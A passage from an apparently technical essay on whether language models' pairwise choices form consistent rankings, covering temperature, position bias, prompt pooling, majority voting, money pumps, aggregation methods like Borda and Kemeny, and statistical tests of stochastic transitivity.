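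The same study tested a related consequence of Luce's rule on twelve models. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, then chose again after the study added a third with a lower expected return and higher risk than either. On a scale where 1 means that the odds between the first two stay the same, as Luce's rule requires, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.12 means that the odds change by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.92 means that they change by about 17%.

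### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. The software draws every token of this text at random, so two samples can take different paths, and the logit gap at the final letter depends on the path. The choice probability is then an average over paths:

p(x,y) = Σ w(r) / (1 + exp(−g(r) / τ)),

where w(r) is the probability of path r and g(r) is the logit gap in favour of x at the end of it.

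Temperature can change the majority of such an average. Suppose there are three equally likely paths with gaps of 3, −1 and −1:

| Temperature | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

At low temperatures each path counts as almost a full vote for the option it favours, so two weak paths beat one strong one. At high temperatures the size of the gap matters more, and the strong path wins. If x also beats y and y beats z at both temperatures, and these are the paths for x against z, the majorities form a cycle at temperature 1 and a ranking at temperature 3. (The example keeps the three paths equally likely. In practice temperature also changes how likely each path is, which can flip the majority too.)

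When the model reasons first, a single run at temperature zero can also miss the majority choice. Suppose the reasoning splits at one word into three paths, one with a 40% probability that leads to the horse and two with 30% each that lead to the kayak. At temperature zero the model always takes the first path and picks the horse. At temperature 1 it picks the kayak in about 60% of samples, so a majority vote over enough samples would likely recover the kayak.

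Reading the probability of the final letter doesn't solve the problem. An experiment in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) helps explain why. They asked models which of two texts was better, with or without writing a brief explanation first, and measured the standard deviation of the probability distribution over the two answers, which would be 0.5 for an even split. On one standard set of comparisons, GPT-4o averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.318 without and 0.215 with.

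They think the model loses its initial uncertainty when it commits to one line of reasoning. But they generated only one explanation for each prompt, at temperature zero, so these figures leave out any disagreement between explanations. GPT-4o might be almost certain of its answer after any given explanation and still reach different answers after different explanations. To estimate the choice probability, a researcher has to sample the reasoning and the answer together many times.

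This is why Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off for all five models. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive. Chawla and colleagues let their reasoning models reason but recorded only the final answer from each sample.

### Pooling several prompts

Averaging over prompts is mathematically the same as averaging over paths. Chawla and colleagues used four versions of each prompt, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian, and showed the options in both orders. Their main choice probabilities pool all eight combinations at each model's default temperature.

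*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the prompt can strengthen or weaken particular biases in a model's choices. It suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, might favour items that come earlier in the alphabet.

Pooling samples from different prompts can also destroy a ranking or create one. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 under one prompt, which ranks x first, y second and z third. Under another prompt they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which ranks y first, z second and x third. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. If one prompt instead gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, each prompt produces a cycle, but the averages are all 0.6, which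 ranks x first, y second and z third.

If the choices under each prompt could come from a mixture of orderings, so could the average pooled across prompts. But the average can also fit a mixture when the choices under the individual prompts don't.

### Option order and the "always pick A" pattern

Models often favour an option because of its letter or position, regardless of its content. When *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered a choice between two identical portfolios, Llama 3.1 8B split its probability about 58 to 42, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B put almost all of theirs on one letter.

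Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern with options that differ. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. They interpret always picking "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, and they average over both orders, which turns the pattern into a 50–50 split. As evidence, they show that this averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices in a wide range of models.

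Suppose the logit gap in favour of x is d + b when x is option A and d − b when x is option B, where d comes from the options themselves and b is the advantage of being option A. The average of the two choice probabilities is then above one half exactly when d is positive, so averaging over both orders recovers the right majority whatever the position bias or temperature. This works because the sign of the summed gaps always determines the majority when there are two equally likely paths, here the two orders, though not when there are three.

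Position bias can still shrink the margin. If d is 1 and there is no bias, x wins 73% of the time. If b is then raised to 5, x wins 99.8% of the time as A and 2% of the time as B, for an average of 51%. Ten samples in each order would usually produce an exact tie, even though d is still 1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids this by averaging the logit gaps instead of the probabilities, which removes b and leaves d.

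Averaging would therefore improve the fit whether "always pick A" meant indifference or a bias strong enough to outweigh a real preference. The better fit is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. The $3,000 example doesn't show this either, only that any preference between the money and the car is smaller than the bias. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $4,000 and the car. If we read both results as indifference, the car ties with both $3,000 and $4,000, and the weak condition fails if the model prefers $4,000 to $3,000. The model's preferences could still be consistent, and the mistake would be treating the ties as indifference.

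A model can pick option A every time without being indifferent between the answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a multiple-choice question about what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four arrangements of the answers, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three arrangements, heat still had 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and option A had the rest. Counting only the top answer in each arrangement would give all four answers one win each, while averaging the probabilities would put heat ahead.

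An average can also hide how much of the result comes from position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which language models choose between pairs of texts. Llama 3.1 70B chose the model-written text in 63% of trials when it judged its own product descriptions. But position decided 72% of those comparisons. In the rest, where the model picked the same text in both orders, it chose the model-written one 83% of the time. The pooled 63% could therefore reflect either a mild preference or a strong one that position often overrides, and reporting the two orders separately would show which.

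Another possible remedy is to let the model express neutrality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models to rate lives in the countries that Mazeika and colleagues had compared. A four-point scale without a neutral option produced a hierarchy of countries, while a five-point scale with one produced more uniform scores. This suggests that forcing a preference can help create a ranking, although rating on a scale differs from choosing between two options and provides little direct evidence about order averaging.

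Some researchers fix the order instead of averaging over it, which can create a cycle even when the underlying scores are consistent. Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the lower-numbered option always comes first, and coming first adds 1.5 to an option's score. Then 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, because the bias outweighs a difference of 1, but 3 beats 1, because a difference of 2 outweighs the bias. In each pair, the winner is chosen 62% of the time.

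Chawla and colleagues repeated their analysis with the prompt and the order fixed, partly to rule out order effects as the cause of the intransitivity they found. The example shows why this check is weaker than it looks. Their pooled analysis guards against a bias of the same size on every pair, because averaging cancels it, but a bias that varies between pairs could still produce violations of transitivity. With gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and a bias of 5 on the third pair only, the averages are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.52, which violate the moderate condition although the gaps fit Bradley-Terry exactly.

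Researchers also disagree about whether these biases attach to the position or to the letter. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which the letter mattered more, and another that found a bias towards "A" in 43 models even with the order of the options randomised. Mazeika and colleagues' standard prompt always labels the first option A, so swapping the options cancels both kinds of bias without separating them. Chawla and colleagues used random letters, but their published algorithm draws them only once for each pair and doesn't specify whether the letters swap along with the options. If each letter stays with its option, neither swapping the order nor drawing more samples cancels a preference for the letter.

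### What independent samples gain and lose

Fresh-context samples are independent because each starts from the same text and uses new random numbers. The main risk is that the sampling procedure changes. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. Chawla and colleagues used only models with public weights, partly because a company can change the model or the default settings behind a hosted service.

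The drawback of independent samples is that no state carries over from one answer to the next. The adviser who ranked her meeting places by distance kept the same ranking all day, so a student who offered her all three pairs on a Monday could have discovered it. If a language model followed a ranking in one sample, we would see only one answer based on it, and an answer such as "horse over kayak" is consistent with half of all possible rankings.

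When a model answers in one token, its calculation is fixed once the prompt is fixed, and chance enters only when the software draws the answer letter. It is therefore hard to see how a ranking could be drawn at random first and the answer then follow from it. A mixture of orderings may match the choice probabilities perfectly, but it can't be a literal account of how the answer came about. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave "as if" they had several orderings.

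When the model writes out its reasoning, this can happen literally, because the randomly sampled text comes before the answer. One sample might begin by giving priority to children and another to people who obey the law, and the answer in each could follow from that priority. Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing the topics of the reasoning to check whether the orderings they inferred are real.

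## Taking the majority: what more samples settle and what they cannot

With the procedure fixed, the simplest way to use the samples is a majority vote on each pair. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the majority relation, whether that relation is a ranking or a cycle, so more samples do not remove a cycle.

### Two triads that look alike in single samples

Consider two triads in which every pair splits 60 to 40. In the *cyclic triad*, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. In the *ranked triad*, x beats y, y beats z and x beats z.

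With one sample per pair, the cyclic triad gives a cycle in the majority direction with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and in the reverse direction with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, for a total of 28%. The ranked triad gives a cycle with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 in one direction and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 in the other, for a total of 24%. Fair coins, as noted earlier, give 25%, so the cycle rate from single samples is nearly the same in all three cases.

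Voting pulls them apart:

| Samples per pair | Vote finds the majority on a given pair | Cycle in the cyclic triad | Cycle in the ranked triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 28% | 24% |
| 11 | 75% | 44% | 19% |
| 25 | 85% | 61% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 94% | 2% |
| 301 | 99.9% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If a is the probability that the vote picks the majority option in one pair, the chance of a cycle is 1 − 3a(1 − a) in the cyclic triad and a(1 − a) in the ranked one. As a approaches 1, the first chance goes to 1 and the second to 0. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, studied contests in which the better of two players always wins with the same probability p. Their result implies that the formula for the ranked triad also applies to longer lists, where a share p(1 − p) of all triads is cyclic on average. So if fifty options have a perfect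 ranking but the higher-ranked option in each pair wins only 60% of the time, about 24% of the triads in a single round of answers will be cycles.

More samples therefore remove the noise around the majority relation but don't change the relation itself. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, simulated the cyclic triad 2,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 100 to 900 per pair. His test requires positive evidence that the majorities form a ranking, and no simulation produced any. Wasson and colleagues read their choice probabilities from the token probabilities, which is equivalent to taking unlimited samples. Even so, 24 of their 60 sets of choices failed the weak condition, which more voting could not have fixed.

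Majority voting has the same limit on questions that have a correct answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote converges on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, extra samples only make the vote more likely to return it. They find that the vote settles within a few dozen samples. That is about right for a lopsided pair, since a vote of 25 samples finds the majority 98% of the time when the split is 70 to 30. A 60 to 40 split needs about a hundred samples to reach the same rate.

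A result that comes out the same every time can still be a cycle, which matters because builders often check a system by running it twice. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures repeatability and cycles separately. Three small language models, all now old, compared homeless households competing for housing and, separately, patients waiting in an emergency department. Qwen 2.5 7B's rankings agreed best from one run to the next on all four datasets, but it also had the most cyclic triads of the three models on three of the four. Someone who checked only whether the rankings repeated would have picked Qwen, even though counting cycles favored Llama 3 8B.

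They also found that comparing more of the pairs makes the final rankings agree better without changing the share of cyclic triads. Majority voting instead repeats the same comparison, which moves the share of cyclic triads towards the share in the majority relation.

### What the rate of one-sample cycles can rule out

With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, so a majority vote with 101 samples per pair would take over 120,000 answers. A single round, with one answer per pair, takes only 1,225, and the share of triads that are cyclic in that round puts an upper bound on how many can have cyclic majorities.

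Write α, β and γ for the amounts by which p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(z,x) exceed one half, with a negative number if the probability falls short. The chance of a one-sample cycle is

(½ + α)(½ + β)(½ + γ) + (½ − α)(½ − β)(½ − γ) = ¼ + αβ + βγ + αγ,

because all the terms with one or three margins cancel. The majorities form a cycle when the three margins are all positive or all negative. In both cases the three products are positive, so the chance of a one-sample cycle is more than one quarter.

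Now take the average of this chance over all the triads in a list and call it q. Every triad with a cyclic majority contributes at least one quarter, and no triad contributes less than zero, so at most a share 4q of the triads can have cyclic majorities. If 2% of triads are cyclic on average in single rounds, at most 8% have cyclic majorities. (One round only estimates q, and the error is awkward to calculate because triads share pairs. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya work out a confidence interval for the case where the options come at random from a large pool.)

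The ceiling is useful only when q is small, because a complete set of majorities can't make every triad cyclic. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out the maximum, which is 14 of the 35 triads for seven options and 5,200 of the 19,600 (about 27%) for fifty. With fifty options, a q of 10% gives a ceiling of 40%, which rules nothing out because it is above that maximum. The ceiling drops below the maximum only when q is below about 6.6%.

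It also works in one direction only, because frequent one-sample cycles don't show that the majorities are cyclic. Take the earlier example with probabilities of 0.95 for x over y, 0.95 for y over z and 0.52 for x over z. The margins around the cycle are 0.45, 0.45 and −0.02, so the chance of a one-sample cycle is 0.25 + 0.2025 − 0.018, or about 43%. This is far above the coin-flipper's 25% and the cyclic triad's 28%, yet the majorities rank x first, y second and z third. The first two answers are nearly always x over y and y over z, so a cycle depends almost entirely on the third answer, which is close to a coin flip.

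If a triad's majorities form a ranking, its cycle rate can be at most 50%. So for a single triad, a rate below 25% means the majorities form a ranking, and a rate above 50% means they form a cycle. Between 25% and 50%, they could form either, and only checking the majority for each pair can show which.

### Near ties

In the same example, voting needs many more samples to settle the close pair, x and z. A vote of 101 samples almost never gets the two 0.95 pairs wrong, but it puts z above x about 34% of the time, and each time this produces a cycle that the majority relation doesn't contain. The margin on that pair is one fifth of the margin in a 60 to 40 split, so matching the reliability of 101 samples on a 60 to 40 split takes about 25 times as many, roughly 2,500.

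If x and z are exactly tied, taking more samples doesn't help. An odd number of votes always produces a winner, and half the time it will be z, so the builder has a 50% chance of reporting a cycle whether they take 101 samples or a million.

Near ties may account for part of the intransitivity researchers see. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the outputs of other models, and found that the judge's choices became less transitive as the models got closer in quality. Noise could produce this pattern without any majority cycle, since the chance of getting a cycle when each pair is sampled once approaches 25% as all three pairwise choice probabilities approach one half.

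One remedy is to count a pair as decided only if the margin is large enough. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does something similar with benchmark results, treating performance measures as voters that compare two models. It counts a measure as abstaining when the two models' scores are nearly equal, and defines the robustness of a cycle as the smallest gap that supports any of its three majorities. The equivalent for samples is to judge a cycle by its closest pair. A cycle with majorities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51 would become a ranking if the 0.51 fell by slightly more than 0.01, whereas a cycle of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 would need one majority to fall by more than 0.2.

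The drawback of tolerance is that near ties aren't always transitive, as with the car that tied with both $3,000 and $4,000. Suppose the builder treats anything between 45% and 55% as a tie. Even a model that follows Bradley-Terry exactly can choose x over y 54% of the time and y over z 54% of the time, which both count as ties, yet choose x over z 58% of the time, which counts as a preference.

How a system handles ties can matter as much as how it samples. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge pairs of responses by votes of four answers, two for each order of the responses. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made repeated answers more consistent but also produced more two-two ties. Scoring the same votes with a coin flip on ties, rather than an abstention, changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage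 points.

### What a vote throws away

A majority vote ignores the size of each margin, and taking margins into account can change which option looks best even when there is no cycle. Suppose a model chooses x over y 55% of the time, x over z 55% of the time, and y over z 95% of the time. The vote ranks x first because x beats both of the others. The *Borda score*, an option's average choice probability against the others, is 0.55 for x, 0.70 for y and 0.25 for z, so it ranks y first. A builder should take x if they want the option that beats every other in a majority vote, and y if they want the option that wins most often across all comparisons.

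The score also helps when combining answers from several prompts. In the radiator question, averaging the probabilities put the right answer ahead, while counting top answers gave a four-way tie. Wang and colleagues compared these two approaches on four language models, all now old, across several ways of asking for a judgment. In 92 of 120 cases, weighting the possible answers by their probabilities agreed with human preferences more often than taking the most likely answer. Much of the difference came from ties, where taking the most likely answer hid a slight preference.

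A vote also drops the minority, which matters if the minority answers belong together. Suppose 60% of a model's answers follow the ranking x, y, z and the other 40% follow the exact reverse. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, which is the ranked triad again. A single ranking with a 40% chance of error on each pair produces the same probabilities. In both cases a large vote returns x, y, z with near certainty, and nothing in the result shows whether the other 40% were slips or a second consistent outlook. (The cyclic triad has an innocent explanation of the same kind, in Condorcet's mixture of three rankings.)

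Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of orderings to people's choices in the runaway-car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, spared children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them. A majority vote over such answers would mostly reproduce the first set of preferences, and the final ranking would not show that the second existed.

Pooling votes across prompts hides whether a judge's choices vary at random or depend on the wording. Feng and colleagues describe two judges that each choose candidate A half the time. One chooses at random under every prompt, while the other always chooses A under half of the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. The pooled vote is a tie for both, but the second judge's answer is fully predictable from the prompt. Repeating each prompt separately distinguishes the two judges, so the tallies for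 each prompt are worth keeping even if the system acts only on the total.

### Three paid swaps

A reliable cycle can be worse than a noisy one for a system that acts on the majority vote. The standard illustration is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) uses in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. His version has fixed preferences, but one can easily add random answers.

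Suppose a system with the choice probabilities of the cyclic triad owns x. A trader offers to swap x for z, then z for y, then y for x, and charges a fee each time that is too small to affect the choice. The majority favours every swap, but a system that accepts all three owns x again and has paid three fees. If the system answers each offer from one sample, it accepts all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. If it takes a vote of 101 samples on each offer, that probability rises to about 0.94.

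Voting protects a system from these offers when its majorities form a ranking, but makes it more vulnerable when they form a cycle. In the ranked triad, the same three offers begin with a swap that the majority rejects, so all three are accepted with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 under single samples and about 0.02 under voting.

A trader can still exploit single samples by repeating an offer after a refusal. With a 60% chance of acceptance each time, a trip round the cyclic triad takes five offers on average, and even the ranked triad takes only about six. The builder can stop this by voting once on each pair and storing the results, provided they form a ranking. The system will then reject a trade of x for z however often the trader offers it. If the stored results form a cycle, the trader can collect a payment on every lap.

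The common objection that nobody would fall for a money pump has less force for sampled choices, because a model that answers in a fresh context has no memory of earlier swaps and no information about later ones unless the builder puts them in the prompt. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the standard story needs a chooser who treats each decision as the last one. Someone who looked ahead could refuse the first swap. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) answers the objection with a sequence of offers designed to work even on people who look ahead.

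Few systems will meet a trader of this kind, but many compare what they have with an alternative and switch if the alternative wins. A software agent that chose between plans this way could cycle through three plans indefinitely, using computation each time.

### What to do with a cycle

The first thing to check is whether an option outside the cycle beats every other option in pairwise majorities. Such an option is called a *Condorcet winner*, and *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) notes that one can exist even when the majority relation is not a ranking. If w beats x, y and z, and those three form a cycle, a hiring tool that has to return only one name can return w and ignore the cycle.

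If the cycle includes the top, the builder has to choose a response. The responses can give different results on the same data. In this example, the model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 60% of the time, and z over x 55% of the time:

| Response | Result | Does it impose an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Report the top cycle | x, y and z share first place | no |
| Abstain | no ranking | no |
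| Borda | x, z, y | yes, by averaging |
| Kemeny | x, y, z | yes, by minimising disagreement |
| Fixed rule | whatever the rule gives | yes, openly |

The *top cycle* is the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. It always exists when there are no ties, and a Condorcet winner forms a top cycle of one. We can then remove the top cycle, find the top cycle of the remaining options, and so on. This ranks the groups without contradicting any majority, but the groups can be large. Suppose fifty options are ranked so that each beats all those below it, except that the last beats the first. A cycle then runs through the whole list, so all fifty share first place, although only 48 of the 19,600 triads are cyclic.

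Abstaining means returning no ranking, or passing the decision to a person. Whether this is sensible depends on the consequences of a delay. An emergency department, for example, still has to choose which patient to see next.

Borda ranks the options by their average choice probabilities, which are 0.675 for x, 0.475 for z and 0.35 for y. It ranks z above y, although the model chooses y over z 60% of the time, because the model so rarely chooses y over x. The ranking also depends on which options are included. In the earlier example where Borda ranked y above x, removing z would have reversed their order.

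Kemeny's method picks the complete ranking that agrees with as many of the sampled answers as possible. For the ranking x, y, z, the expected agreement over the three pairs is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.95 answers out of three. The second-best ranking, z, x, y, gets 1.85, and Borda's ranking gets 1.75. When three options form a cycle, as here, the method overrides the closest majority, which is the 55% for z over x. Longer lists require a search through the possible rankings, and ten options have 3.6 million of them.

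So Borda and Kemeny rank different options second, and the samples can't show which ranking is right. Any complete ranking of a cyclic triad must contradict at least one majority, and these methods differ in which one they contradict and why. Pokharel and colleagues object to this in housing allocation, where a household's place in the queue can depend on how the method happened to resolve the contradictions.

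Neither method can rank the options in the cyclic triad with its three probabilities of 0.6. Every option has a Borda score of 0.5, and three rankings tie for first under Kemeny. Each option is chosen over one of the others with probability 0.6 and over the remaining one with probability 0.4, so any method that uses only the choice probabilities and treats the options alike must leave them tied. The software will usually print a ranking anyway, because the observed proportions from 101 samples are rarely all equal. Sampling noise then decides the order, and another run may well give a different one.

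A fixed rule avoids this. The builder might keep the current option unless another beats it and everything else, give priority to the earliest application, or draw lots. Because such a rule has nothing to do with the model's preferences, it is easy to see that the builder chose the order. A Borda or Kemeny ranking is easier to mistake for the model's own preference, so whoever publishes one should also report the cycle and the method.

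*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment that finds cycles in a model's choices between resources in a game, then asks the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove them. If the model agrees, this doesn't reveal an order in the original choices. The new prompt is a new procedure, and the choices it produces could also contain cycles.

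## Testing whether the ranking is real with finite samples

With finite samples, some sample majorities may differ from the true majorities. The sample majorities can then form a ranking when the true ones form a cycle, or the reverse. The number of samples a researcher needs depends mainly on how close the closest pairs are to an even split, and on whether the aim is to show that a ranking exists or that it doesn't.

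### How many samples make every majority right

Suppose x beats y with probability at least ½ + h, so that h is the margin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it implies that x fails to win a majority of n samples with probability at most exp(−2nh²). With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that any of them comes out wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep that sum below 5%, we need

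n ≥ ln( (m(m − 1)/2) / 0.05 ) / (2h²).

Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, and the natural logarithm of 1,225/0.05 is about 10.1. If every choice probability is at least 0.1 from one half, the formula gives 506 samples per pair, or about 620,000 answers in all. If the closest is only 0.05 away, it gives 2,022 per pair, or about 2.5 million answers.

| Smallest margin | 3 options | 7 options | 50 options |
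|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 52 | 76 | 127 |
| 0.10 | 205 | 303 | 506 |
| 0.05 | 819 | 1,209 | 2,022 |
| 0.01 | 20,472 | 30,202 | 50,533 |

Going from three options to fifty multiplies the samples needed per pair by only about 2.5, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement. The bound overestimates the samples needed, and an exact binomial calculation lowers the 506 to about 380, but the number depends on the margin under any calculation. Because the researcher doesn't know the margins in advance, h has to be the smallest margin worth detecting.

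A few close pairs can require most of the samples. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,225 pairs split 90 to 10 and the other 25 split 55 to 45. By the same formula, each lopsided pair needs 32 samples and each close pair needs 2,022. The close pairs are 2% of all pairs but need 57% of the samples.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but they need not be identically distributed. It therefore still holds when half the samples show x first and half show y first, with h as the margin of the choice probability averaged over the two orders.

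### Evidence against a ranking and evidence for one

Most older tests assume that weak stochastic transitivity holds and check whether the data contradict it. If a researcher picks one triad in advance and the votes form a cycle, each of the three majorities has to be convincing for the cycle to count as evidence against transitivity. With 100 samples per pair, 59 wins on each is enough at the 5% level, since a fair coin gives 59 or more heads about 4.4% of the time. The cycle from Tversky's first participant, with 14, 12 and 17 wins out of 20, falls well short because a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 flips about a quarter of the time.

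A test of this kind easily misses real cycles. With 20 samples per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, each majority needs at least 15 wins. In a true cycle where each option beats the next 60% of the time, all three pairs reach 15 wins only about 0.2% of the time. Failing to detect a cycle therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a ranking exists. Toyoda notes that failing to reject the weak condition shows only that the evidence against it is insufficient.

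More options create more chances for a false alarm. Five options make ten triads and 20 possible cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise studies that considered only the one cycle they expected, and others that ran a separate test on each pair without allowing for the number of tests. The usual correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the tests, so each test quickly loses power as options are added. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend testing all the constraints at once.

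A joint test compares the best fit that satisfies the weak condition with the best fit overall. When the votes contain a cycle, the best transitive fit sets at least one choice probability to exactly one half. This puts the fit on the boundary of the allowed region, where the standard chi-square tables don't apply. Iverson and Falmagne's correction for this problem reduced Tversky's five significant violations to one.

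Counting cyclic triads does not solve the problem, because a single reversed pair can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 101, where larger numbers beat smaller ones with one exception. There is one cyclic triad if the exception is that 0 beats 2, but there are 100 if it is that 0 beats 101. If 0 and 101 are close to even, one unlucky vote could produce all 100 cycles. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, objected to a numerical "index of intransitivity" in a 2010 brain study by Kalenscher and colleagues because it was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified that study's participants using explicit models.

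### Toyoda's test for a ranking

Toyoda reverses the usual test. His null hypothesis is that the weak condition fails, so rejecting it is positive evidence for a ranking.

For each triad, we take the three sample proportions in the direction of a cycle: x over y, y over z, and z over x. In a cycle, all three are on the same side of one half. In a ranking, one is on the opposite side from the other two. We measure how far each proportion r lies from one half by

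D(r) = 2n [ r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − r)) ].

D is zero when r is one half, and it grows with r's distance from one half and with the number of samples. We add up D for the proportions above one half, do the same for those below, and keep the smaller sum. That sum measures how much worse the data fit if we force the triad to the edge of a cycle. The test statistic is the smallest such sum over all the triads. We reject the null hypothesis at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels when the statistic exceeds 2.95, 4.23 and 7.29, respectively.

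Suppose a triad has 100 samples per pair, and x beats y, y beats z and x beats z 60 times each. The proportions for x over y, y over z and z over x are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and D is 4.03 for each. The D values for the two proportions above one half sum to about 8.05, and the one below gives 4.03. The statistic is the smaller of these, 4.03, which is just under the critical value of 4.23 and has a p-value of about 5.6%, so the test does not establish a ranking. One more win for x over z would raise the statistic to 4.88, which is enough to establish one.

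If the true probabilities are all 60%, x reaches 61 wins over z only 46% of the time. The test therefore succeeds less than half the time at this sample size, although the votes form a ranking about 98% of the time. By a normal approximation, an 80% chance of success requires about 210 samples per pair.

The value 4.23 comes from the case in which the test is most likely to go wrong. Suppose x and y are exactly tied, y and z are exactly tied, and z always beats x. This violates the weak condition, but whether the votes look like a ranking depends on how the two tied pairs turn out in the sample. A quarter of the time, the majorities favor x over y and y over z, which completes the cycle, and the statistic is zero. Half the time, one of these majorities is reversed, and in large samples the statistic behaves like the square of a standard normal draw. In the remaining quarter, both are reversed,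 and it behaves like the sum of two such squares. This mixture exceeds 4.23 with probability 5%.

The false-positive rate does not grow with the number of options, so the same critical value applies to three options or fifty. If the weak condition fails, at least one triad violates it. The test can wrongly report a ranking only if that triad passes, which has a probability of at most about 5%. Requiring the other triads to pass too can only make a false positive less likely. Toyoda proves that the worst-case rate is the same as with three options, and the rate stays close to 5% in his simulations with up to 15 options.

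The number of samples per pair needed to establish a real ranking grows with the number of options. If fifty options form a perfect ranking in which every pair splits 60 to 40, an 80% chance of establishing that ranking takes about 770 samples per pair. For comparison, 506 are enough to get every majority vote right with 95% confidence. The researcher needs more than that because the margins must also be wide enough to rule out a cycle.

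Near ties between neighbours in the ranking do little to weaken the test. For a triad ranked x, y, z, the statistic is the smaller of D for x against z and the sum of D for the other two pairs. If x and y are nearly tied but both clearly beat z, both quantities are large and the triad passes. Swapping x and y would change the ranking but not create a cycle. So a sample can be large enough to show that a ranking exists but too small to determine the order of every pair.

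### Stopping early

Toyoda's test uses the same number of samples for every pair, and he leaves unequal numbers to future work. *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) develops a test that samples each pair only until its majority is clear. The simplest version takes the fixed number of samples given by Hoeffding's bound. A better version stops once one option leads by enough wins.

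For fifty options and a smallest margin of 0.1, the required lead is about 25. When a pair splits 60 to 40, the favored option's lead grows by 0.2 wins per sample on average, so reaching the required lead takes about 125 samples instead of 506. A pair that splits 90 to 10 takes about 31.

Haddenhorst and colleagues also skip pairs that can't affect the answer. If y clearly beats both x and z, the three can be ranked whichever of x and z wins. Skipping these pairs saves few samples when all the options form a ranking, since at most 17 of the 1,225 pairs among fifty options can be skipped. It saves far more when there is a cycle, because the test can stop once it finds one. In their simulations with four to eight options, this test mostly needed fewer comparisons to confirm a violation as options were added, while the version that decides every pair needed rapidly more.

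The guarantee depends on the assumed margin. If h is set to 0.1 but a pair splits 55 to 45, the wrong option gets the lead of 25 about 0.7% of the time, instead of the planned 0.004%. With an exact tie, either option is equally likely to get that lead. In Toyoda's worst case, with two exact ties and one certain result, the test will therefore declare a ranking three times out of four if it runs long enough. His simulations confirmed that the test's error rate rises well above 5% as samples accumulate.

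The error matters even though the ranking z, y, x contradicts no majority in that example. If the two ties were instead 0.501 in favour of x over y and y over z, the same votes would come from a true cycle. Haddenhorst and colleagues' test can still be the better choice when the assumed margin is justified. Toyoda found that, with h set to 0.04, it generally detected rankings more often than his own test when every pair split 55 to 45. When every pair split 65 to 35, his test reached high power sooner, especially with 15 options.

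Assuming a minimum margin does not make the moderate or strong condition testable in the same way. Haddenhorst and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any test of these conditions with guaranteed error rates needs an infinite expected number of samples. The weak condition depends only on which side of one half each probability lies, and a minimum margin keeps every probability away from one half. The moderate condition can depend on whether p(x,z) is 0.7 or 0.6999 when p(y,z) is 0.7, and the margin doesn't rule out such close comparisons.

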